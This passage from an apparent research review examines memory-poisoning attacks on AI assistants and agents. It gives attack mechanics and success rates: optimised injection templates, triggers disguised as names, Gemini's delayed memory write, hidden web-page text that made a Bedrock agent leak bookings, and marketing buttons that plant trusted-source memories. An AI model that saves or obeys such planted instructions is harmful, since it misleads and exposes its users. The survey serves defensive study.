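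Comparing everything with the original can also flag real policy changes once they add up. If the shop itself raised its limit from $20 to $35 over two years, the same filter would flag the correct figure. The operator would need to update the trusted original whenever the real policy changed, without letting the assistant's own notes alter it.

Some simulated attacks looked more suspicious at one stage and less so at the next before they took effect. A monitor could miss these attacks if it flagged only a steady rise in risk or stopped checking after a few normal steps. The researchers therefore recommend evaluating an agent's behaviour over a whole sequence of interactions.

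How well that works depends on what the operator records. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) examines monitors that have access only to an agent's tool calls. When the surrounding software inserts memories automatically, a log of tool calls contains no sign that the agent has received a poisoned entry. Such a log would show OpenClaw's memory searches but not the automatic loading in HERMES, the agent that Dash and colleagues found far easier to poison. A monitor might still detect an unusual action afterwards, and developers could also log automatic retrieval.

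Testing whether gradual change influences an agent more than sudden change would require a controlled comparison, even if a complete log were available. In the shop example, researchers could give some assistants the $70 limit in one message and others the same limit in ten steps, then compare how many assistants adopted it and in how many cases a filter caught it. The article reports no such comparison. It does provide evidence that slow drift can delay detection, which gives the attacker more time but does not necessarily make the false memory more persuasive.

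## Documents that plant false memories for later conversations

Split claims and slow drift need several inputs, but a single document can poison later conversations if it leads the assistant to save a false memory about its user. Suppose a customer asks her personal assistant to summarise a laptop review, and text hidden in the review makes the assistant save a note that she only buys one brand. Weeks later she asks which laptop to get, and the assistant recommends that brand as though the preference were her own. Pulipaka and colleagues call this sleeper memory poisoning. In their setup, the attacker controls only text that the user gives the assistant to read. The attacker can't read or edit the memory and takes no part in the later conversation.

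### How the tests worked

Pulipaka and colleagues built 700 cases, each pairing a genuine text, such as a news article, a court ruling or a piece of code, with a false memory. In 500 cases, the memory was meant to change what the assistant says. It might be a brand preference, a political view or an invented fact about the user's health. In the other 200, it was meant to change what an agent does, for instance by raising the threshold for a security alert from five failed logins to fifty.

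The attacker inserts the false memory into a reusable template and adds the result to the document. A language model developed the template by drafting candidates, testing them on practice documents and stand-in assistants, criticising the ones that failed and trying again. The attack can also reword the false memory to resemble questions the user is likely to ask later, so that a search is more likely to find it.

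The experiments tested six models as the assistant, in two kinds of memory system. In the tool-based system, the assistant decides when to save something. In the other, a separate model called the memory manager reviews each exchange afterwards and decides what to save. The manager sees the user's question and the assistant's reply but not the document, so a false claim in the document can reach the manager only if the assistant repeats it.

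A language model judged the results. It counted a false memory as saved only if the saved text kept the attacker's meaning, and as used if it judged from the later conversation or the agent's log that the memory had had an influence. Its verdicts matched human ones in 97.5% of agent tasks. Agreement was weaker for conversations, with a weighted kappa of 0.73 (1 is perfect agreement).

### How often the assistant saved the false memory

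The table gives write rates with no defence in place.

| Model | Conversation, assistant saves | Conversation, manager saves | Agent action, assistant saves | Agent action, manager saves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 80.4% | 97.0% | 61.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 75.0% | 91.5% | 46.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 13.6% | 6.5% | 5.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 54.2% | 67.0% | 59.0% |
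| Kimi-K2.6 | 95.0% | 78.8% | 81.0% | 65.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 96.2% | 86.4% | 88.5% | 82.5% |

The headline success rates, 99.8% for GPT-5.5 and 95% for Kimi-K2.6, come from the condition most favorable to the attacker, in which the assistant saved its own memories and the false memory was about conversation. They also depend on the search for a good template. In the same condition, an older attack that disguised the false claim as a user review succeeded only 4.2% of the time on GPT-5.5, although it reached 79% on DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

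A separate manager lowered the write rate for every model, and a stricter manager would have lowered it further. Pulipaka and colleagues replayed 70 exchanges per assistant through five managers. Claude Haiku 4.5 saved the false memory in 24% of the exchanges, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the most permissive of the five, saved it in 64%. The figures in the table come from runs with Flash-Lite as the manager.

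The write rate also depends on the rest of the system. The researchers reconstructed the developers' standing instructions for the GPT, Claude and Gemini assistants, mostly from leaked copies. GPT-5.5's write rate dropped when they gave it the instructions and document format of Claude or Gemini, so the 99.8% write rate describes GPT-5.5 in one particular system. The researchers also tried a selection of successful attacks by hand on the ChatGPT and Claude websites, where each assistant saved the false memory in 24 of 25 trials.

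Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted best in the main tests and often told the user why. In tool-based runs where nothing was saved, it explicitly refused in 42% of the conversational cases and 61% of the agent cases. GPT-5.5 did so in 2% or fewer and usually just answered the user's question, which protects the memory but doesn't warn the user about the document.

### From a saved memory to a changed answer

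For the later stages, Pulipaka and colleagues put 400 of the false memories into fresh sessions, without the original document. They tested half in conversations of three to six turns and half in simulated OpenClaw tasks. In each group, only half of the sessions concerned the subject of the false memory. A separate model chose which memories to retrieve. The ranges below cover all six assistants.

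| Later session | Retrieval rate | Use rate, once retrieved | All three stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Related conversation | 90–95% | 42–85% | 41.0–73.9% |
| Unrelated conversation | 3–8% | 0–6% | 0–1% |
| Related agent task | 94–98% | 60–89% | 3.0–66.0% |
| Unrelated agent task | 13–18% | 6–17% | 0–5% |

The paper claims that false memories cause the attacker's intended action in 60% to 89% of cases. That range is the use rate for related agent tasks, which counts only attempts in which the assistant saved the memory and a later search returned it.

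For GPT-5.5 in related conversations, the write, retrieval and use rates multiply to

0.998 × 0.92 × 0.54 ≈ 0.50.

An attack with a write rate of 99.8% would therefore change a later conversation on the same subject about half the time. The same calculation for related agent tasks gives 0.915 × 0.96 × 0.79, or about 69%. GPT-5.5 saved these memories slightly less often but acted on them more.

The write rate can mislead readers about which assistant is safer. GPT-5.4 saved 99.4% of the conversational memories and Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved only 64.2%, yet multiplying the three rates gives about 40% for both. Claude used a retrieved memory 69% of the time, compared with 42% for GPT-5.4.

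These products are approximate because the researchers didn't measure the retrieval and use rates on memories written by the attack. Claude saved too few of the attack's memories to test, so they asked each model directly to save the false memories. If a model refused, they substituted a version another model had saved. The last column of the table comes from a separate analysis that followed the attack's own memories through all three stages. The highest figure in that column for related agent tasks is 66%, whereas multiplying GPT-5.4's separate rates gives 79%, so multiplication can overstate the risk.

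### What selective memory writers keep

The attack paper *MemPoison*, which shares its name with Gao and colleagues' benchmark, tested A-Mem, LangMem and Mem0, three memory systems that extract and rewrite information. This processing might filter out some poison. Each agent started with 2,000 harmless memories. The attacker added one poisoned entry through a single turn of conversation, rather than through a document. The attacker tied the false claim to a trigger, a chosen phrase that had to appear in a later question for the attack to work.

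The table shows attack success on a personal assistant, meaning how often it gave the attacker's answer to later questions that contained the trigger. MINJA uses no fixed trigger, so its false records were written for particular questions. The first column shows, for comparison, a system that stores everything word for word.

| Attack | Stored word for word | A-Mem | LangMem | Mem0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
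| AgentPoison | 72% | 31% | 2% | 2% |
| MINJA | 45% | 26% | 3% | 3% |
| MemPoison | 99% | 89% | 83% | 95% |

Selective writing nearly eliminated the two older attacks, AgentPoison and MINJA, on LangMem and Mem0. AgentPoison's trigger has no natural connection with its false claim, so the writer may drop the trigger as noise, reword it or store it in a separate entry. A later question containing the trigger then fails to retrieve the claim. MINJA depends on a chain of reasoning, which the writer may shorten or break up.

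MemPoison avoids these losses by making the trigger look like a name and writing a sentence in which the trigger and the false claim depend on each other. Memory writers tend to keep names unchanged and to store such a sentence as one fact. The attack succeeded 77% to 95% of the time across the three memory systems and three kinds of agent.

Another comparison in the paper suggests that these memory writers don't filter out false claims. When the attacker stated the false claim plainly, with no trigger, the three systems saved it in 87% to 100% of attempts. They never retrieved it for the test questions, which had no particular connection to it. But in Pulipaka and colleagues' tests, false memories caused harm without a trigger when the user raised the same subject. Defenses against odd phrases would therefore do little to stop a planted memory that states a plausible preference for a laptop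 brand.

The model that decides what to save can greatly affect whether an attack succeeds. In HERMES, where one model both writes memories and answers questions, *MemPoison* succeeded only 12% of the time with Claude Opus 4.6, compared with 71% to 100% for the six other models. When Mem0 wrote the memories and Claude only answered, the rate was 88%. Similarly, in tests by Pulipaka and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved 6.5% of the false memories meant to change an agent's actions, but acted on such a memory in 60% of related tasks when it was already in place. Both models seem to have rejected new claims much more often than the same claims already in memory.

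### Where attacks fail most often

*Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents* (Zang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared seven attacks in a setting closer to the sleeper attack. The poison arrived in the results of a tool the agent called, and the attacker never contacted the agent. The experiments paired each of three agent frameworks with each of four memory systems, using GPT-5.4 throughout. Each memory held 1,000 harmless entries, including the correct answers to the test questions. The table shows averages across the 12 combinations for four of the attacks. "Sleeper" is the paper's adaptation of the attack by Pulipaka and colleagues, and PipePoison is the paper's own attack.

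| Attack | False claim saved | Any memory from the poison retrieved | Attack succeeded overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GhostWriter | 41.8% | 75.8% | 32.0% |
| Sleeper | 40.6% | 80.5% | 35.7% |
| MINJA, adapted | 58.3% | 87.6% | 48.2% |
| PipePoison | 76.1% | 94.2% | 73.4% |

Multiplying across these rows would be a mistake because the last column already covers all three stages. The middle column can be higher than the first because it also counts memories that lost the false claim during writing.

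Most unsuccessful attempts failed when the false claim was supposed to be saved to memory. Sleeper failed at this stage in about 59% of attempts, and only another 5% of all its attempts failed later. For each of the seven attacks, the later stages lowered the success rate by about 10 percentage points at most. A false claim saved with its meaning intact usually went on to influence the agent.

GPT-5.4 saved at least 80% of the conversational memories in the original experiments, twice Sleeper's rate here. Zang and colleagues used different memory systems, different false claims and their own version of the attack, so the cause of the gap is unclear. The amount of other material the agent reads may be one factor. When the tool returned ten items instead of one, PipePoison's write rate fell from 75–83% to 52–61%, presumably because the poison made up less of the material.

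Attackers also face a trade-off between the stages. Zang and colleagues measured it by running four of the attacks on the four memory systems. Adding words to help a later search find the poison lowered the write rate from 59.4% to 47.3%. The memory writer then undid part of the benefit when it rewrote the text, which can remove the words that a search would match. Searches found the original text 93.1% of the time but the rewritten memory only 77.9%.

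PipePoison tries to balance these demands by testing drafts on the attacker's own copies of memory systems, finding the stage that limits the attack and revising the text for that stage. Using several different systems helps the poison work on unfamiliar ones. It still succeeded 58% to 64% of the time when it had been developed without the target's memory system, agent framework or models. Revising drafts further to meet a stricter standard raised success from 73% to 91% on the system used for development but lowered it from 67–69% to 46–58% on others.

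True memories gave much less protection here than in Sunil and colleagues' health-record tests, where six existing records nearly eliminated the attack. PipePoison still succeeded 59% to 69% of the time with 3,000 harmless memories in the store. Its drafts had been tested against competing memories on the same subject, and the search returned five entries, so a poisoned memory only had to be one of the five.

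### Effects over later conversations

Pulipaka and colleagues describe one poisoned document as affecting many later conversations, but they tested each false memory in only one later session. Their results therefore show how a memory's influence varies with the subject, but not whether it changes over time. Multiplying the retrieval and use rates suggests that once GPT-5.5 has saved a false memory, it retrieves and uses it in about 76% of related agent tasks and 2% of unrelated ones. If one task in twenty were related, the memory would affect about 5% of all tasks.

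Two tests measured the attack after a delay, and in both it held steady or weakened. *MemPoison* measured success after 10 to 40 rounds of harmless dialogue. The success rate fell from 96% to 92% when the system merged related memories, from 96% to 95% when it updated them, and from 95% to 90% when it forgot some. Merging harmed the true memories more than the planted ones, since accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 93% to 81%.

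Zang and colleagues tested PipePoison on a system that ranks older memories lower as new ones arrive. Without this penalty for age, the attack succeeded 67% to 73% of the time. With the penalty, after 100 further sessions, it succeeded 57% to 66% of the time if the new memories were on other subjects and 49% to 59% if they were on the same subject as the false one.

One write gives the attacker many chances, but nothing in these experiments makes later chances more likely to succeed, so the attack persists without compounding. Planting extra copies can improve the odds. In a store of 8,000 harmless entries, the assistant retrieved *MemPoison*'s poison nearly every time with one copy and every time with two, while AgentPoison and MINJA needed more copies to do as well. That gain comes from the attacker's extra work, not from the passage of time or the assistant's own behaviour. Pulipaka and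 colleagues suggest that repeated exposure to poisoned documents could also strengthen their attack, but they used only one document per session.

The tests over time also leave out propagation, in which the assistant acts on the poison and saves the results. The poison is most likely to grow this way, but the sessions between saving the false memory and the final test contained harmless dialogue or added harmless memories. To detect growth, researchers would have to follow the poison through sessions in which propagation occurs.

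## Memory poisoning attempts against products in use

In the experiments described so far, researchers planted the false memories themselves. The evidence on products already in use comes from reports of real attempts and from researchers' demonstrations. The reports show that people want to poison memories, but rarely whether they succeeded. In the demonstrations, the attack worked at least once, on an account or agent the researchers controlled.

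### Buttons that ask an assistant to remember a company

The best-documented attempts come from ordinary businesses. On 10 February, Microsoft (2026) reported that companies were using "Summarize with AI" buttons to plant recommendations in readers' assistants. Each button is a link that opens an assistant with a prefilled message. The message contains a request to summarize the page, as the reader expects, and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it first in future.

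The reader only has to click the button for the assistant to process the message as if the reader had typed it. Readers can see the message in the web address by hovering over the button, but few are likely to check.

According to the Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast's *AI Recommendation Poisoning* (2026), Microsoft researchers found these links while investigating other kinds of prompt injection. Over 60 days of reviewing AI-related links in email traffic, they identified 50 distinct prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries, including health, finance and legal services. One company sold security products. Most of the examples Microsoft published are instructions to treat a site as an authority on some subject, but the most aggressive prompts contained complete marketing copy, with product features and selling points. Microsoft traced the trend to free code packages and website plugins,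 which their makers advertise as a way to get cited by AI assistants.

The 50 prompts are a minimum, since the review covered email and would have missed buttons that appeared only on websites. Microsoft doesn't report how many links it examined, how many emails contained each prompt or how many people clicked. The figures therefore show that the practice has spread across industries, but not what share of links or users it affects.

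Microsoft writes that the effectiveness of memory poisoning attempts varied between assistants and changed over time, but it doesn't report how often the attempts wrote to memory or measure whether they changed later answers. In a demonstration with a fictional website, the assistant saved the site to its memories as a trusted source. The report's example of a finance chief who signs a multi-year contract based on a poisoned recommendation is hypothetical.

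Laboratory success rates don't fill this gap. Pulipaka and colleagues found that assistants often acted on false preferences they had saved, but the researchers had refined their attack through repeated testing. The companies' prompts are plain requests, and an assistant might save "this site is a trusted source" without it having much effect on later answers.

On the other hand, the companies have an advantage over the author of a poisoned document because their request arrives as the user's own message, and an assistant with a memory is supposed to save what its user asks it to. A defence that treats text from documents and web pages as untrusted may not identify the request as an outsider's. The assistant would have to detect that the message came from a link, or ask the user to confirm the new memory.

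Microsoft lists several protections in its Copilot assistant, including filters for known injection patterns and a page where users can view and delete saved memories. It reports that in multiple cases it could no longer reproduce previously reported behaviour. Microsoft doesn't identify these cases or report similar retests for the other assistants that the links can open, including ChatGPT, Claude, Perplexity and Grok.

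A planted memory of this kind normally affects only the person who clicked. Search Engine Land, a trade publication, attributes much of the debate about AI buttons to people confusing a change in one user's memory with a change in how the assistant behaves for everyone. Its account of why bloggers add the buttons is more sympathetic than Microsoft's. Many readers already paste recipes and articles into an assistant, then ask it their later questions instead of returning to the blog. A button that only requests a summary serves those readers without poisoning the assistant's memory.

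Microsoft raises one risk that would amount to compounding. Many of the promoted sites have comment sections or forums where strangers can post. If an assistant has saved such a site as authoritative, it might give more weight to a false claim in a comment, even if the commenter had no connection with the company. Microsoft did not test this.

### A web page that reaches an Amazon agent's memory

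In October 2025, Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, published *When AI Remembers Too Much*, which demonstrates an attack where the poison came from a web page and the user never saw it. The team built a travel assistant with Amazon Bedrock Agents, a service for developers. The assistant could book and cancel trips and read websites. Each user had a separate memory, so the attack could affect only the user who brought in the page.

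The attacker has to persuade the user to give the assistant a link. The assistant fetches the page, which contains instructions invisible to a human reader, and answers the user normally. When the session ends, a language model summarises it for long-term memory. The session record includes the full text of the web page, and the attacker has written the hidden instructions to look like part of the summariser's task. The summariser copies them into its summary, which the system saves.

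Bedrock Agents loads these summaries into the agent's standing instructions at the start of every later session, so the poisoned text reaches the agent without a search. In the demonstration, the user came back several days later to book another trip. The assistant made the booking correctly but also sent the booking details to the attacker's server by requesting a web address that contained them. Nothing in the conversation revealed this to the user. Developers can set the service to keep memories for up to 365 days.

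Amazon's summariser received the page itself, unlike the memory manager in Pulipaka and colleagues' tests, so the poison could reach memory without appearing in a reply. A user who read every reply would have found nothing wrong.

Palo Alto Networks Unit 42's demonstration used hidden instructions to steal data. The same method could presumably plant a false fact, such as a change to an airline's refund rules, but Unit 42 did not try this. It also did not report a success rate, so it is unclear how often the attack worked.

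Amazon's representatives welcomed the research but considered the problem easy to mitigate with Bedrock Guardrails, an optional filter that can screen for prompt attacks. The researchers had left this filter off. Unit 42 agrees that the filter and another built-in check on user input can mitigate the attack, and it doesn't regard the attack as a flaw in Bedrock itself, but it reports no tests with either protection on. Palo Alto Networks sells products that it recommends for protection against such attacks, so both companies have a commercial interest in how readers judge the remedy.

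Whether the attack still works depends on how a developer has configured the agent. Amazon announced no change to the service in its response. An agent with the same settings could still be vulnerable, although a newer model might resist the text that Unit 42 used.

### A delayed write to Gemini's memory

The third case involves a consumer product, Google's Gemini. In February 2025, the security researcher Johann Rehberger described on his blog, Embrace The Red, how a document could add false memories to Gemini. His post, *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation*, explains that Gemini generally did not use sensitive tools, apparently including the one that saves memories, while processing untrusted material. A document that simply asked Gemini to save something would probably have failed.

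Rehberger got around this by delaying the request by one turn. The user uploads a document and asks for a summary. Hidden text in the document leads Gemini to include in its summary an instruction to save certain facts if the user gives a common reply such as "yes". The summary ends by offering to tell the user more. When the user accepts, Gemini treats the reply as a direct request from the user and saves the attacker's facts.

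In the test, these facts included an age of 102 and a belief that the earth is flat. Rehberger then asked Gemini how old he was to confirm that it would use what it had saved.

The attack works only if the user uploads the document and then replies in the same conversation. Rehberger calls the technique a bit of a phishing attack for this reason, though he thinks getting a user to continue a conversation is probably not hard. The user also has two chances to notice the attack. A careful reader could spot the conditional instruction in the text of the summary, and Gemini displays a notice with a link to the saved memories whenever it adds one.

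Conversation helps the attacker in this case. Chang and colleagues found that earlier turns weakened a poisoned document, but those turns contained no poison. Here the first reply puts the attacker's instruction into the conversation history, and a memory write that Gemini would normally have blocked succeeds a turn later. This resembles compounding within a session, although one demonstration isn't enough to measure how much the delay raises the chance of success. Dash and colleagues later tested the same idea on OpenClaw and HERMES, using commands that took effect only after a routine confirmation.

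Rehberger had discovered the delay technique in late 2023, when Gemini was still called Bard, and described it in an earlier Embrace The Red post, *Google Gemini*. Techzine reports that Google responded to the earlier attacks by restricting how Gemini displayed links, which closed a route for stealing data but did not stop delayed tool use. Rehberger reported the memory version in December 2024. Google rated it low in likelihood and impact, and left open whether the product team would fix it.

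Rehberger promised to update his post if Google changed anything, and a year later he had not updated it. This is only weak evidence that the attack still works, because Google could have fixed it without telling him, and Gemini has since gone through several generations of models. No public retest appears to settle the question. Google does not claim to have solved the wider problem of indirect prompt injection, and Gavish (2026) writes in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that it is not one a company solves and moves on from.

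### How common the attempts are

Broader searches have found many hidden instructions aimed at AI systems but reveal little about memory. In April 2026, Google published a search of Common Crawl, an archive that captures two to three billion web pages a month. Google's researchers looked for known injection phrases, had Gemini classify the matches and checked the results by hand. Most of the initial matches were harmless, often because the page was an article about prompt injection.

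The real injections included pranks, attempts to keep AI systems off a site and requests to promote a business. A small number were meant to steal data or delete files, but Google judged them unsophisticated and saw no sign that attackers were using researchers' published methods at scale. Malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gives no counts, so the increase could be a few dozen pages or several thousand.

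This search would probably have missed most of what Microsoft found. It started from phrases that included commands to ignore previous instructions, but a request to remember a company as trusted need not contain such a command. Common Crawl also leaves out email, private documents and most social media.

Palo Alto Networks Unit 42 was more alarmed in March 2026, concluding from its own monitoring that attackers were actively using hidden web instructions. Its main example was a scam advertisement with hidden text meant to make an AI reviewer approve it, but the researchers knew of no confirmed case in which such text had fooled an ad-checking system in use. They ranked attacks by the attacker's intent because defenders can seldom see which attacks succeed.

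Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* compared Google's findings with those of the security company Forcepoint and reported that neither company had found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns. Forcepoint did find the same injection templates on several domains, which suggested to its researchers that some attackers share organised tools. Microsoft saw something similar in the plugins behind the summary buttons.

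One case outside marketing does involve memory. *ClawdPwned* audited 2,556 publicly available skills, which are add-on packages that give the OpenClaw agent new abilities, and judged 49 of them (about 2%) likely to be malicious. The audit identifies one that poisons the agent's memory with attacker-controlled content. Like Microsoft's links, a skill in a public repository is evidence of an attempt and doesn't establish that anyone was harmed.

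Security staff still describe memory poisoning mainly as a future threat. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* covered Forcepoint's threat model in August 2026. In IT Pro's later article, *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?*, David Kasabji of the security firm Conscia says that mainly researchers are demonstrating the technique. The article concludes that attackers are not yet using it broadly.

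This is compatible with Microsoft's findings if "attackers" means criminals, since Microsoft attributes every case it found to a real business. By early 2026, at least 31 companies, as well as researchers, had tried to poison memories, and the companies used free tools.

The lack of known victims is also less reassuring than it would be for most attacks, because a successful campaign could go unreported for a long time. Kasabji points out that memory poisoning may involve no malware, stolen password or compromised account for security software to find. A poisoned assistant might recommend the wrong supplier weeks after the user clicked a link, and the user would have little reason to connect the recommendation to the link.

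For now, the most likely harm is a biased recommendation. Businesses can profit from these even if the attack rarely works. Suppose 10,000 readers click a poisoned button and all of them later ask the assistant a purchase question. If the poisoned memory is written, retrieved and used in only 1% of cases, about a hundred readers will get an answer that favors the company, which may be worth the small cost of a plugin. The evidence for more serious harm, such as the data theft in Unit 42's test, still comes from demonstrations.

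The companies that run the assistants could measure much of this instead of guessing. They could count how many of the known links led to a saved memory, then ask the assistant the same purchase questions with and without that memory. Microsoft is well placed to do this for Copilot because it has both the prompts and the assistant, but its report contains no such test.

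## One poisoned message followed through up to sixty sessions

Yang and colleagues followed a planted memory well past its first use, the point where the demonstrations on Amazon's and Google's products stopped. In their benchmark, MemoryDojo, an agent reads one poisoned message and then does up to 59 more tasks, saving and retrieving memories as it works. The attacker does nothing further, so any effect on a later task has to come through memory, and the results can show whether the poison strengthens, holds steady or fades over time.

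### Tasks, memory systems and measures

The agent works in four simulated environments: an office suite, a travel service, a bank and the chat program Slack. Yang and colleagues took 97 tasks from AgentDojo, an existing test of prompt injection, and arranged them into 155 sequences, with one session per task. Ninety-three sequences stay within one environment and run for 3 to 35 sessions. Another 31 mix all four environments and run for 5 to 60 sessions. The last 31 repeat the mixed sequences after about 50 harmless conversations have been added to the agent's memory.

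The attacker places the poison at the end of one tool result, normally in the first session. The attacker has one goal in each domain, such as getting the agent to send $10 to the attacker's account or recommend a particular hotel. Every later session starts with only the request and the memories the system retrieves. When the session ends, the record sent to the memory writer leaves out those retrieved memories, so the poison can't multiply just by being retrieved and saved again. It spreads only if the agent repeats it or acts on it, or if the memory system incorporates it into other entries.

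For each run j, let t_0 be the poisoned session and T_j the last one. Let z_{j,t} be 1 if the agent carried out the attacker's aim in session t, and 0 if it didn't. Per-task reach is the share of later tasks on which this happened:

per-task reach = Σ_j Σ_{t>t_0} z_{j,t} / Σ_j (T_j − t_0).

Sequence reach is the share of runs in which z_{j,t} was 1 at least once after t_0. Suppose two runs each have four tasks after t_0, and the agent sends the attacker money on three tasks in the first run and none in the second. Per-task reach is then 3/8, and sequence reach is 1/2.

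The five memory systems store different information. A-MEM saves each session as a note and links it to related notes. Graphiti turns sessions into a graph of people and things, then returns short facts about how they are connected. Mem0 extracts short facts. Memora also extracts short facts, but it can trace a fact back to the full session record. Letta has a small core memory that goes into the agent's input in every session, plus a larger store that it searches. In the main tests, GPT-5.6 Luna ran the agent and the memory systems, and judged whether a memory contained the poison.

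### The first session compared with later ones

The table shows results for the single-domain sequences. "First session" is the share of runs in which the agent carried out the attacker's aim while doing the task that exposed it to the poison.

| Memory system | Plain poison: first session | Plain: later tasks | Plain: sequences | Optimised poison: first session | Optimised: later tasks | Optimised: sequences |
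|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 25.3% | 21.0% | 45.7% | 19.4% | 44.0% | 71.0% |
| Graphiti | 23.1% | 7.8% | 24.7% | 4.3% | 9.3% | 30.1% |
| Letta | 24.2% | 15.3% | 16.7% | 25.8% | 46.3% | 50.5% |
| Mem0 | 21.0% | 7.9% | 14.5% | 9.7% | 21.0% | 39.8% |
| Memora | 23.1% | 20.4% | 38.7% | 24.7% | 29.8% | 66.7% |

Plain poison worked better in the first session than in later tasks on all five systems. The gap was small on A-MEM and Memora and large on Graphiti and Mem0. Mem0 saved the poison in only 61% of runs. The other four saved it in some form at least 97% of the time, so the differences among them arose after that step. A-MEM returned poison for 90% of later tasks and Graphiti for 33%. In one banking run that Yang and colleagues inspected, Graphiti had stored the message word for word, but the facts it returned did not include it. When a search did return poison, the agent acted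 on it about a quarter of the time, but only 14% of the time on Mem0.

With optimised poison, the order reversed on every system. A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had rewritten the poison over several rounds, using a description of the memory system and the results of practice sequences. Yang and colleagues kept the version with the highest per-task reach in later practice sessions, regardless of its success in the first session, as long as the agent still completed enough of its ordinary tasks. First-session success fell on A-MEM, Graphiti and Mem0, while later success rose.

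This selection would be expected to produce a reversal, so the reversal doesn't show that a given text becomes more effective once it is in memory. The reversal also depends on the model. With GPT-5.4 mini running both the agent and the memory, the same optimised texts did better in the first session on all five systems (52% against 24% on A-MEM, for example). The first session had the higher rate in ten of the 15 combinations of memory system and model that didn't use Luna.

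*When Malicious Instructions Persist* (Huang, Zhang and Jia, 2026) makes a similar comparison on two real agents, Claude Code and OpenClaw, running on DeepSeek and Qwen models. A document contained an instruction to remember a rule that would make the agent disclose private information during routine work, for instance by adding the attacker to a calendar event. Claude Code leaked information in about 32% of the sessions in which it read the document. It saved the rule 66.9% of the time and followed it in 81.7% of new sessions. Since the second figure is higher than the first, the new sessions must have started with the rule already in memory, and the two together imply a leak in roughly 55% of attempts. OpenClaw leaked more often in the first session (about 61%) than in later ones (roughly 41%). Some of Claude Code's higher rate in later sessions may come from the difference in requests,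 since the later request always called for the kind of task the rule targeted, while the first was an unrelated question.

### Copies the agent makes

MemoryDojo also measures propagation. Yang and colleagues compared the memory before and after the poisoned session to identify the original poisoned entries. They counted any poisoned entry that appeared later as propagation. They sorted the searches that returned poison into three groups by whether they returned originals, copies or both. The table shows how each group's share changed from plain to optimised poison.

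| Memory system | Originals only | Copies only | Both | Agent acted on retrieved poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 60% → 37% | 8% → 13% | 32% → 50% | 23% → 47% |
| Graphiti | 82% → 63% | 5% → 18% | 13% → 20% | 23% → 30% |
| Letta | 77% → 46% | 2% → 1% | 21% → 53% | 24% → 64% |
| Mem0 | 78% → 54% | 1% → 4% | 21% → 42% | 14% → 29% |
| Memora | 62% → 48% | 7% → 12% | 31% → 40% | 24% → 32% |

Copies appeared on every system. Averaged over the five systems, searches that returned poison included a copy 28% of the time with plain poison and 50% with optimised poison. Most of these copies were retrieved alongside an original, so they exposed few additional tasks. Even with optimised poison, copies were the only poison present in about 12% of later tasks on A-MEM and Memora and about 5% or less on the other systems. If propagation makes the attack much stronger, it must mainly make the agent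 more likely to act on what it retrieves.

Yang and colleagues suggest that this may happen because several entries with the same instruction can look like an established practice. The agent did act on retrieved poison more often where copies were more common, and Letta had the largest rise in both, but this correlation has at least two other explanations. Optimisation changed the wording, and the new wording could have both persuaded the agent more often and led to more copies. Causation could also run the other way. When the agent sends money to the attacker, the session record includes the transfer and the memory writer may save it, so an agent that obeys more often would produce more copies even if the copies had no influence on it.

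To separate these explanations, an experiment would have to delete the copies before each new task, leave the originals in place and compare the results with those from an untouched memory. Gao and colleagues used deletion this way to show that the pieces of a split claim worked together. Xiong and colleagues intervened on ordinary errors in AgentDriver, a driving agent. They gave the agent the same retrieved examples for each task but saved the correct solution instead of the agent's output, so its mistakes couldn't enter memory. MemoryDojo has no such comparison. Wang and colleagues, whose evidence on recurring faulty rules is also correlational, point out that this kind of feedback doesn't necessarily amplify an error.

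Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Bad Memory*, tested more directly whether an agent's earlier obedience affects its later behaviour. They put a harmful rule in a file the agent treats as memory, then gave the agent a task, a harmless session, and a second task to which the rule also applied. The table shows how often the agent followed the rule on each task, with ten trials per combination. The Claude models ran in Claude Code and the GPT models in OpenAI's Codex.

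| Model | Print the user's private key | Install a vulnerable package | Recommend a credit card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 60% → 100% | 80% → 10% | 10% → 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% → 0% | 70% → 90% | 0% → 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 30% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 40% → 20% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% → 0% | 80% → 10% | 100% → 90% |

The rate rose in two of the twelve combinations, fell in six and stayed at zero in four. Haiku's rise from 60% to 100% is the most likely case of compounding. On the first task it had written the key-printing code into a program file, and Gadgil and colleagues think it complied later because it found that file and treated it as a precedent. Still, the difference is only four trials. Haiku had followed the same rule 80% of the time in a separate one-task test, and nobody ran the second task with the earlier file removed.

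An attack could also become less effective once an agent had obeyed it. Haiku and GPT-5.5 mostly stopped installing the package because it was already installed. An earlier attack of a different kind may also make an agent more resistant. Opus installed the package in 90% of one-task trials, but never did so when the private-key rule had come first. GPT-5.5's rate fell from 80% to zero under the same condition. Gadgil and colleagues suggest that the blatant rule led both models to treat the subtler one as suspect.

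Whether the rule stayed in the file did not depend on whether the agent obeyed it. Opus always refused to print the key but left the rule in the file in all ten trials, so a weaker model could later follow it. GPT-5.2 deleted that rule every time. It never installed the package, but in one published example it copied the installation rule into the file that Codex loads at the start of every session. An agent can therefore spread poison to a more prominent place without acting on it.

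### Whether the effect fades

In the mixed sequences, most later tasks were unrelated to the poison's aim, and this lowered its reach. On Memora, the agent carried out the aim in 24.0% of later tasks in the poison's own domain and 3.2% of tasks in other domains. The search still returned poison for 71% of the tasks in other domains, so the difference arose mainly because the agent rarely acted on it, perhaps because an instruction about payments has little bearing on a request to compare rental cars. Letta had the highest reach outside the poison's domain, at 6.4%, and Graphiti had none.

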